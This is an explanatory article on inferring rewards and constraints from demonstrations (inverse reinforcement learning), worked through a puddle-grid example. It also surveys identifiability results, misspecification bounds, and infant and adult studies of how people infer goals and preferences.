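Whether a learner records a cost or a ban matters most when the task changes. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that rewards transfer to new tasks efficiently only if the learner represents safety explicitly instead of as a penalty. Suppose the next detour takes ten extra steps. A learner that settled on *c* = 3 after seeing the detour on map C will wade, which is wrong if the expert was obeying a ban. A learner that inferred a ban will take the detour, even if the expert's cost was 3 and wading would have been better.

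*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a correctly inferred ban may not transfer. A driver who must not hit a tree also avoids every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the whole tube leads to the same best behaviour as forbidding only the crash, so no one can tell from safe demonstrations which rule the driver followed.

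On the puddle grid, the tube is just the puddle, because the walker can always turn away at the last moment. If a ring of ice made walkers slide into the puddle, the expert would keep off the ice as well. The learner couldn't tell whether the ice itself was forbidden or only the water, so a robot with good grip that used the learned constraint would avoid the ice unnecessarily.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, and about 200 pairs of start and goal positions around a circular obstacle. The learned constraint closely matched the tube for both cars, and the tube was larger for the sluggish car. A constraint learned from a sluggish car therefore makes an agile one too cautious. A constraint learned from a very agile car transfers well to a sluggish one, because the very agile car's tube is little more than the obstacle.

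They suggest learning from several cars that handle differently and treating a state as forbidden only if all the learned constraints forbid it. For rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives algorithms for choosing the environments in which to watch the expert, so that fewer demonstrations are needed to find a reward that transfers.

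### What if the ordinary cost is unknown too?

Recent methods have relaxed many assumptions, but most still have to be given the ordinary reward. Zhang and colleagues learn from the demonstrations how the environment responds to actions, then use this model to generate better-scoring alternatives to short stretches of the expert's path. They prove that an alternative must break the constraint if it would still score higher when followed by the best allowed continuation, because otherwise the expert could have taken it. On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the main rival method. They list the need for a known reward as a limitation.

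*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) requires that the learner know the reward in advance and that the reward contain no penalty for breaking the constraint. The paper considers this reasonable for many robots, whose task may simply be to take the shortest or fastest path. For the puddle expert, this assumption settles much of the question in advance, because it rules out a puddle penalty in the ordinary reward, which is one of the explanations the learner is trying to test.

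If the learner doesn't know what the expert was minimizing, it can't tell which paths would have been better by that measure, so it can't use the second kind of condition in Chou and colleagues' program. It knows only that the demonstrated cells are safe. In the five-by-five example, the number of possible forbidden sets after four demonstrations goes back up from 3 to 256, including the empty set, which means nothing is forbidden.

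Even the detour on map C then proves nothing about the puddle. Suppose an expert who doesn't care about puddles enjoys the view from the top row and values each cell there at half a step. Going up, along the top row and down again takes six steps but feels like 3.5, fewer than the four steps of the straight path. This expert would take the same route if the puddle weren't there. Scobee and Sastry's experiment with volunteers suggests recording walks without the puddle first, then checking whether the route changes when the puddle is added. This works as long as the expert's other preferences stay the same.

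Some methods infer rewards and constraints together. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this relatively unexplored and warns that it can greatly increase the ambiguity, because each problem is already ambiguous. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* tries it on a six-by-six grid with forbidden water. The 20 demonstrations come from two simulated experts, one who likes grass and one who likes rocks, and the algorithm must infer both their preferences and their shared constraints. It correctly forbids the water, but it also forbids several dry cells that neither expert happened to visit.

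That method gives water a reward weight and also allows a ban on water cells, which makes a large penalty especially hard to tell apart from a ban. In the whole-path model, a ban is the limit as the penalty *c* grows, so a large enough penalty fits any set of dry walks almost as well as a ban does.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes an alternative to inferring a constraint. The learner treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only combines paths the expert has demonstrated. Like copying the expert's path, this doesn't require knowing why the expert chose those paths, only that they were safe.

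## How does the answer depend on what the expert knew and could do?

Every bound on *c* so far came from a route the expert did not take. The inequality *D* ≤ *W* + *kc* holds only if the expert knew about the other route, could have taken it, knew where the puddles were and compared the two routes correctly. The table drops these assumptions one at a time.

| The expert | What the observer sees | Observer's conclusion | Correct conclusion |
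|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't notice the puddle | straight across map C | *c* ≤ 2 | none |
| thinks map B's puddle is on the direct path | a six-step detour on map B, through the real puddle | *c* ≤ −2 | *c* ≥ 2 |
| doesn't know that the direct path is open | the detour on map C | *c* ≥ 2 | none |
| can't get past a low fence that the map doesn't show | the detour on map C | *c* ≥ 2 | none |
| follows a habit from when a wall stood where the puddle is | the detour on map C | *c* ≥ 2 | none |
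| sees only two steps ahead | wading on the shorter of two lanes | *c* ≤ 2 | *c* ≤ 10 |

The false belief about map B misleads the observer most. An expert who thinks the puddle is on the direct path goes around it, either above or below, and every detour above runs through the real puddle. When the expert goes above, the observer sees them take six steps and get wet when four dry steps would have done. The observer infers that the expert would walk two extra steps to get to a puddle, when in fact the expert was willing to walk two extra steps to avoid one.

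In the last row, one lane reaches the goal in 8 steps with a puddle at the sixth, and a separate dry lane takes 10. The expert sees the puddle only after walking four steps down the short lane. Going on takes 4 more steps plus the puddle penalty *c*, while turning back and taking the dry lane takes 14 steps, so the expert wades through if *c* is below 10.

The estimate of *c* will be too high if the observer wrongly assumes that the expert knew about a wet route and could take it, and too low if the expert had no dry route or didn't know about the puddle. Habit and short foresight can cause either error. An expert who got used to walking straight across map C before the rain will seem not to mind puddles, while one who sidesteps a puddle without seeing that the way around is ten steps longer will seem to mind them a great deal.

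A dry walk on map A is also weaker evidence of aversion if the expert may not have seen the puddle. If an averse expert notices the puddle with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the 70 shortest routes at random, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.06 to 1 + 1.06*q*, which is 1.53 when *q* = ½. A wet walk then multiplies the odds of aversion by 1 − *q* instead of ruling it out.

### Options the expert didn't have

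In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set, meaning the options a person chose from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they notice its flashy packaging and miss a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

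They measured the damage on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in one set, and a robot inferred the person's rewards while assuming a different set. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the error helped. There were 24 trials of each kind.

| Class | Who has the best option? | Robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
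|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | both | leaves some options out | 0.04 |
| A2 | both | adds some | −0.04 |
| A3 | both | leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | only the robot's set | adds some | 0.228 |
| B3 | only the robot's set | leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. Such cases can happen when the expert picks the best of several bad options, and that option is the worst of those the robot thinks the expert had. Suppose an expert knows only two routes, one through three puddles and one through five, and takes the first. A robot that overlooks the second route, and assumes the expert turned down dry routes of the same length, will conclude that the expert likes puddles.

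In a fifth grid, a small, realistic bias led to a regret of 0.666 for the robot. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best route to the goal was long and crossed lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. The evidence that A2 helps is thin, because a mean of −0.04 over 24 trials with a standard deviation of 0.49 could easily be chance. A large set can also cause the error on map C. If an indifferent expert goes around only because they don't know the direct path is open, a robot that assumes they had that option makes a B2 error. If the expert has *c* = 3, the same assumption is a harmless A2 error, because they would have gone around anyway.

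### When the record leaves something out

Sometimes the expert knows more than the observer. Suppose the puddle on map C dries up between showers, and the record contains the expert's steps but not the weather. An expert who hates puddles goes around on the quarter of days that are wet and walks straight across on the rest. An observer who thinks the puddle is always there would conclude that the expert avoids it on only 25% of walks. If the observer models the expert as noisily optimal with β = 3, they would infer a puddle cost just under 1, even if the true cost is 50.

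Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in medicine. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors make mistakes. The data fit careless doctors and a missing measurement equally well. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors' decisions make sense and ask how much information must be missing to explain them.

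Their method first fits one reward function to all the records. It then keeps that function fixed and gives each record *n* its own correction *z*_*n* to the rewards, as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*(z_n,x_{nt})\rVert \le \zeta.$$

Here *x*_*nt* is the information recorded at time *t*, *a*_*nt* is the expert's action, π\* is the best policy under the corrected rewards, and ζ is how much mismatch the researcher will accept. The size of the corrections measures how much may be missing.

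In a simulated navigation task, the expert turned left or right according to a signal hidden from the method. A single reward function predicted 67.9% of the moves near the fork, and adding a separate correction for each record raised this to 99.6%. Separate corrections would be expected to improve the predictions, so their size is better evidence of hidden information. The average correction was 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent ones. In real records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care, it was 13.7 when the method was given only the time, 13.6 when it was also given some weakly predictive measurements, and 5.6 when it was given everything recorded.

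The corrections detect missing information only when it makes one record differ from another. If the expert never learns that the direct path on map C is open, every walk goes around. The method then fits all the walks as aversion in the shared reward function, without any corrections.

Economists often treat seemingly random choices in a similar way. They assume that the person sees part of the situation that the researcher doesn't, so a deliberate choice looks random from outside (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Kang points out that a standard version of this model, in which private tastes vary from moment to moment, predicts exactly the same data as a model in which the person values randomness for its own sake. An observer who sees the expert occasionally walk through a puddle therefore can't tell whether the expert had a reason to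 do so that day.

### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Suppose the expert is unsure whether there is a puddle on map C and gives it probability *p*. The straight path has an expected cost of 4 + *pc*, and the detour costs 6. Going around therefore shows that

$$pc \ge 2.$$

An expert who is certain there is a puddle and has *c* = 2 satisfies this condition, and so does one who thinks there is a one in ten chance of a puddle and has *c* = 20. The walk restricts only the product of *c* and the probability the expert assigns to the puddle.

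Rawat and Rust report that, in general, a person's choices cannot determine their reward function, discount factor and beliefs all at once without further restrictions. If the reward is known, the beliefs can be recovered, as in tennis, where the server's goal is known.

Two other economics papers also infer beliefs by first determining preferences. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), choices between outcomes that are certain determine a person's utilities, up to scale and an added constant. Choices between pairs of uncertain options then determine the distribution of the person's beliefs. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) covers people with limited attention for learning about their options. Once all the utilities are known, a researcher can in principle recover even mistaken beliefs. But if the researcher doesn't know the beliefs in advance,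 the choices reveal only certain features of some of the utilities.

On the puddle grid, the observer could start with maps where every puddle is visible. If the observer infers from these that *c* = 3, and the expert then walks straight across map C, the expert must have thought the probability of a puddle there was at most 2/3.

Without such a first stage, the observer can put a prior on both unknowns and update them together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that play repeated games. It infers a model's preferences along with decision-making parameters such as its discount factor, so uncertainty about those parameters carries over into the estimate of its preferences.

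For map C, suppose that every *c* from 0 to 10 and every *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the expert otherwise chooses perfectly.

| What the expert does | Average *c* if the expert surely knew of the puddle | Average *c* if *p* is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| goes around | 6 | 6.7 |
| walks straight across | 1 | 3.4 |

The estimate after wading changes much more, because ignorance of the puddle can explain wading but not a detour. The detour becomes slightly stronger evidence of a large *c*, since an expert who went around despite doubting that the puddle was there must dislike puddles more.

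### A puddle-lover who plans badly

Every expert so far has pursued their aims sensibly, given what they knew and could see. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the expert acts sensibly. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

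An expert might love puddles, with *c* = −3, but get the sign wrong when planning and treat every puddle as a penalty. This expert goes around on map C and, on every map, acts exactly like a competent planner with *c* = 3. Moving the puddles, which settled the question for a perfect expert, therefore cannot distinguish between these two.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, there is also some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that no statement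 about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. To apply this rule, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. The table lists some explanations of an averse expert's policy.

| Planner | Reward function |
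|---|---|
| finds the best route | −1 per step, −3 more per puddle |
| finds the worst route | +1 per step, +3 more per puddle |
| follows the observed policy, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's move in each cell, 0 for any other |
| takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the expert's move in each cell, 0 for any other |

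The last three are degenerate, meaning they fit any policy and explain nothing about it. The argument that simplicity does not rule them out has four steps.

1. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can also generate it, by running the planner on the rewards. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate explanation consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so all three are among the simplest explanations there are.
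3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds only two minus signs. The exact opposite of the intended reward function is therefore about as simple as the intended one.
4. For real people, the intended explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

The first three steps need a programming language in which operations such as negation and finding a maximum are short. Someone could always invent a language with a one-character name for the intended explanation. Including running time in the measure of complexity doesn't make the rule work either.

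The fourth step is a conjecture. An accurate account of a person has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers, so the observed policy doesn't settle which account is reasonable.

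The fourth step looks wrong for the puddle expert, because "finds the best route with *c* = 3" is a very short description of what the expert does on every map, and may be the shortest. But even if only the third step holds, we still can't tell from simplicity whether the expert loves puddles or hates them.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people rarely mistake something they love for something they hate. This assumption would rule out an expert who loves puddles but avoids them by mistake, though no record of walks could support it.

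One could also look at how the expert reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. They would first have to know what each part of the procedure stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

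Researchers can also build known human biases into the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists several such attempts. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate future, and Singh and colleagues modelled people who are sensitive to risk. Chan and colleagues tried many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. In the two-lane example, an observer who knows that the expert sees two steps ahead gets the right bound, *c* ≤ 10.

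A third approach is to learn the expert's biases from tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The expert could play a game on a screen, losing one point for every step and three for every puddle. With the same two lanes, the player loses 10 points in the dry one and 11 in the wet one. A player who repeatedly takes the wet lane isn't planning the whole route, and the observer can use that when interpreting real walks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested learning the planner and the rewards in two separate steps, and according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties. The approach also assumes that people plan the same way in a game as they do in real life.

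### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong the model can be before the inference fails. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three most common models, assuming unlimited data. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

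| Assumed model | Errors allowed if only the best policies must match | Errors allowed if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | none | fails even if the model is right |
| Noisily optimal, with β | any expert who tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | only a wrong β |
| Noisily optimal, with a bonus for randomness | no simple description | only a wrong size of bonus |

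It is therefore much safer to assume that the expert makes some mistakes than that the expert is perfect. Varied, careless mistakes don't distort the inferred reward as long as the best action is still the most common one in every cell. An expert who is indifferent to puddles but doesn't know about the direct path on map C violates this condition, because they make the same mistake every time.

None of the three models tolerates an error about the discount factor or about how moves work. For the discount factor, the reason is potential shaping. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the expert's is γ₂. Adding shaping with γ₁ makes no difference to the fit in the observer's model, but the added reward can be rewritten as

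$$\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets doesn't change the expert's optimal behavior. The rest is a real reward for entering *s'*, and there is no limit on Φ. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and each puddle has a potential of −500, the observer can add a penalty of 5 for entering a puddle without seeing any change in the fit.

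An error about how moves work causes a different problem. Behaviour reveals at most a move's average reward over its possible outcomes, so an observer who has the probabilities of those outcomes wrong can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the average wrong.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine whether small misspecifications cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. They cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated, no matter how small the error in the discount factor or the transitions. Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, because most of a reward function may be shaping that doesn't affect behaviour. Two functions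 whose remaining parts are tiny and opposite can therefore lead to almost the same policy.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possibilities may avoid some of them. The simplified walk does this by leaving only *c* unknown. If an expert with γ = 0.99 goes around on map C, the correct bound is *c* ≥ 1.93, while an observer who ignores discounting gets *c* ≥ 2. A small error in the discount factor then causes only a small error in the puddle cost, provided the expert cares only about steps and puddles.

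## How do people tell a purpose from a coincidence?

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that people can infer one another's aims only because they already assume something about how aims lead to behaviour. Psychologists have found one such assumption in infants under a year old, who expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Infants can't report what they expect, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so most of the experiments measure looking time.

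### A jump over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró published the best-known of these experiments in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the rectangle. The small circle then either made the same jump over empty space or went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight approach.

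A control group saw the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and the circle jumped anyway. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, so jumps aren't just more interesting to watch. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds. Liu (2022) describes later versions in which real people reach over a barrier, and Liu and Spelke (2016) find that even six-month-olds expect agents to keep the effort of their actions low.

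Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call the underlying rule the principle of rational action. A goal explains an action only if the action is the most sensible way to reach that goal in the circumstances. An observer who knows two of the action, the goal and the obstacles can therefore infer the third. Csibra, Biro and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested this with a screen that hid the ground under the jump. When the screen was removed, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle. The jump was their only reason to expect an obstacle, since no law of physics required one there.

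Only a departure from the efficient path therefore needs a reason beyond the goal. The lower bound on *c* has the same asymmetry, since the detour on map C showed a dislike of puddles but the dry walk on map A did not.

Csibra and Gergely argue that infants can apply the principle using only the obstacles they can see and the outcome, without attributing beliefs or desires. They note that this fails when someone acts on a false belief. An observer who reasons this way would misread the expert who goes around an imaginary puddle on map B, because the observer would consider only the real puddle.

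Infants also settle some ambiguities that efficiency leaves open. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes a 1998 experiment by Woodward in which a person reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The person might have wanted the bear or just been reaching for that spot. Woodward then swapped the toys. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when the person reached to the other place for the same toy. The first reach fitted both explanations equally well, so the infants' preference for the toy explanation works like a prior.

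### The lamp and the forehead

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, studied what infants copy. An adult leaned forward and switched on a lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants could try the lamp themselves.

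In the results published in 2002, 69% of the 13 infants in the hands-free group used their foreheads, compared with 21% of the 14 in the other group. The researchers' explanation depends on the option the adult passed up. If her hands were free, she could have used them, so the forehead presumably had some advantage. If her hands were occupied, she had no easier option, and her choice showed nothing about the merits of using a forehead. (An adult performing for an infant may also be trying to teach, which would change what her choice shows.)

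Other psychologists agree that the infants were reasoning about the adult's action, but think they understood it as her choice rather than judging its efficiency. A more serious challenge came from researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig, who repeated the experiment and concluded that a distraction had probably caused the difference, according to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*. An adult wrapped in a blanket is an odd sight, and infants looking at the blanket may not notice what she does with her head.

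This disagreement resembles the one about the puddle. The infants who didn't use their foreheads may have judged that they didn't need to, or the blanket may have distracted them from the demonstration. Letting infants get used to the blanket first would help separate the two explanations, because more of them should then copy the adult if the blanket was a distraction, but not if they were reasoning about her hands. With only 27 infants, the original result is weak support for rational imitation. The experiments with the jumping circle don't depend on that result, since they involve neither imitation nor a blanket.

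### Effort as a measure of value

If people avoid unnecessary effort, the effort they make shows how much they want something. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants draw this conclusion. An animated character jumped over a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump over a medium one. For a second target, it jumped over the medium barrier but refused a high one. Both targets then appeared at equal distances on level ground, and the character went to one of them.

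Liu and colleagues assume that the character acts when the reward of reaching a target exceeds the cost of getting there. Its choices then bracket both rewards:

$$C_{\text{low}} \le R_1 \le C_{\text{medium}} \le R_2 \le C_{\text{high}}.$$

The second target must therefore be worth at least as much as the first. This conclusion depends on the refusals, because the jumps alone show only that *R*₁ is at least the low cost and *R*₂ at least the medium one, so *R*₁ could still be larger. On the puddle grid, the observer likewise needed to see the expert go around on some maps and wade on others to bound *c* from above and below.

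The infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and with gaps of different width.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, lower-value target chosen | Looking time, higher-value target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
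| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The ramps ruled out the length and speed of the movement as explanations, and the gaps ruled out its height. Infants varied widely, with standard deviations of 11 to 18 seconds, so no single experiment is strong evidence. But all three gave the same result, and Liu and colleagues had fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance. Of the several computer models of the infants' expectations that they compared, only one with general notions of both cost and reward explained these results and earlier findings such as the jump over nothing.

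### Inverse planning in adults

Adults can give numerical answers, which allows a much closer comparison with the likelihood calculation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand actions by running a model of planning backwards:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\;P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment}).$$

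This is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning used to infer a destination instead of a reward function. The agent is noisily optimal and incurs a penalty of 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal.

Sixteen participants watched animated "aliens" move across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

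When the wall was solid and the alien went around it, participants rated A and B about equally likely, since the route was short for both. When the wall had a gap but the alien took the same route, they rated B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

To see how the model produces this effect, suppose going around the wall saves four steps on the way to A, and going through the gap saves four steps on the way to B. With β = 0.5, an agent heading for A goes around the wall 88% of the time, and one heading for B does so 12% of the time. Seeing the agent go around therefore multiplies the odds that it is heading for A rather than B by about 7. Without a gap, both agents have to go around, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the two experts on map B.

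Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model with a simple rule of thumb. In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the alien's path and judged what it had been heading for at an earlier point on that path. The table gives the correlations between predictions and average ratings.

| Assumption about the alien | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
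| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change along the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It has one final goal but may stop somewhere first | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: it wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that a rule using only the last step scored 0.96. Better evidence for inverse planning comes from the trials where the last step fitted A and B equally well but the alien had earlier gone around a wall instead of through its gap. Participants evidently remembered the shortcut the alien had passed up, since they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-step rule predicted about equal ratings.

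Participants also made sense of paths that no single goal could explain. When an alien went around a wall with a gap and then turned towards B, participants quickly switched to thinking that B was its goal. The best-fitting model treats this path as a change of mind, whereas the model with one fixed goal can only treat the detour as a mistake.

### The options someone turned down

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied how people infer someone's preferences for candy, rather than for destinations, from a choice between bags. They gave students 47 cards, each showing the bag someone chose and the bags that person rejected. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X.

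The model adds up the values of the candies in each bag and assumes the chooser is noisily optimal. Jern and colleagues illustrate the model with a simplified case in which each candy is worth 1 or 2 to the chooser, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expected value of X before any choice is therefore 1.40.

| Bag chosen | Bags left | Expected value of X afterwards | Probability of the choice if no candy beats X |
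|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 | 0.82 |
| X | A | 1.51 | 0.59 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 | 0.42 |

The first choice gives no evidence of a preference for X, because both bags contain it. The last choice is the strongest evidence that someone likes X best, even though it is the choice such a person is least likely to make. Someone who doesn't like X best would be even less likely to make it, and the strength of the evidence depends on comparing these two probabilities, as in a likelihood ratio.

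The model that makes this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, where 1 means the same order, with no parameters fitted to their answers. A version that used only the probability that someone who likes X best would make the choice had a correlation of −0.51. Psychologists call that shortcut pseudo-diagnostic inference. An observer who used it on the puddle grid would take any dry walk as a sign of aversion to puddles, because an averse expert would walk that way.

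In a second experiment, two rules of thumb conflicted. Lee chose a bag with X and A over two other bags of two candies each, while Rachel chose X alone over two single candies. Lee turned down more candy, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but Lee may also have wanted A. Participants judged that Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts. In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others always to choose what is best for them, so people's assumptions are closer to the noisily optimal expert than to the perfect one.

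### Purpose where there is none

The students did treat some uninformative choices as more revealing than others. Five cards had only one bag to take, and on eight others every bag contained X. None of these 13 choices is informative about X, and the model ranks them equally. The students could have ranked them equally too, but they placed the eight cards above the five. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that nobody chose anything. When there is a choice, people seem to treat it as some evidence of a preference for X, even if it couldn't have shown one.

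If the same holds for routes, a dry walk along the row on map B would seem more deliberate than a dry walk down a corridor that is the only way through, although both walks have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Judgments were also less consistent when the options were unpleasant, as puddles are for an expert who dislikes them. Another group of students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The model's correlation with their average ranking fell to 0.90, and the students agreed less with one another. For 21 of the 39 students in the analysis, a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks in the chosen set, predicted the ranking better than the full model. The best feature differed from student to student.

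People can see purpose even in things that have none. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that adults attribute mental states to simple moving shapes even when told not to. According to Csibra, infants also attribute goals to shapes that show no sign of life or self-propelled motion, as long as they move efficiently. He describes this as a bias towards interpreting events in terms of goals. An efficient path can lead infants to assume a goal, though it gives them no reason to look for an obstacle.

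The close fits in adults don't test this bias. Baker and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that every alien was heading for a goal, so the ratings show how well people work out an agent's purpose, not whether they notice when it has none. Jern and colleagues' cards also made the task easier by showing every option the person had turned down. Someone watching a walk across map A sees one dry path and would have to work out how many equally short routes were wet.

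## What changes when the expert is trying to teach?

An expert who knows that someone is learning from their walk may choose a route for what it reveals. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cook who washes their hands after touching raw chicken in a way that a novice will notice. Their model of showing has three layers.

1. A noisily optimal expert simply does the task. This gives the probability of every path under every reward function.
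2. A learner sees a path *j*, assumes that the expert was simply doing the task, and uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each reward function, *P*_learner(*R* | *j*).
3. A teacher whose reward function is *R* favours paths that lead this learner to *R*:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{learner}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, and when α is large the teacher almost always picks the most informative one. Researchers call the learner in step 2 literal. A pedagogic learner assumes the expert chooses paths as in step 3.

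### Choosing a route for the learner

Suppose a teacher with *c* = 3 has only map A to work with. The learner is literal, thinks *c* = 0 and *c* = 3 equally likely, and assumes that experts choose one step at a time with β = 3. The teacher could take this ten-step route, with the steps numbered:

```
.  .  .  .  G
.  .  .  .  9
2  3  P  .  8
1  4  5  6  7
S  .  .  .  .
```

The teacher walks up to the puddle, backs away, then approaches it from below and turns aside again. An expert who was only trying to reach the goal would not do this, whether or not they wanted to avoid puddles.

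| Route | Steps | Learner's probability of aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Along two edges of the grid | 8 | 50% |
| Past the cell left of the puddle | 8 | 67% |
| The route drawn above | 10 | 80% |
| The same with one more approach | 12 | 89% |
| The same with two more approaches | 14 | 94% |

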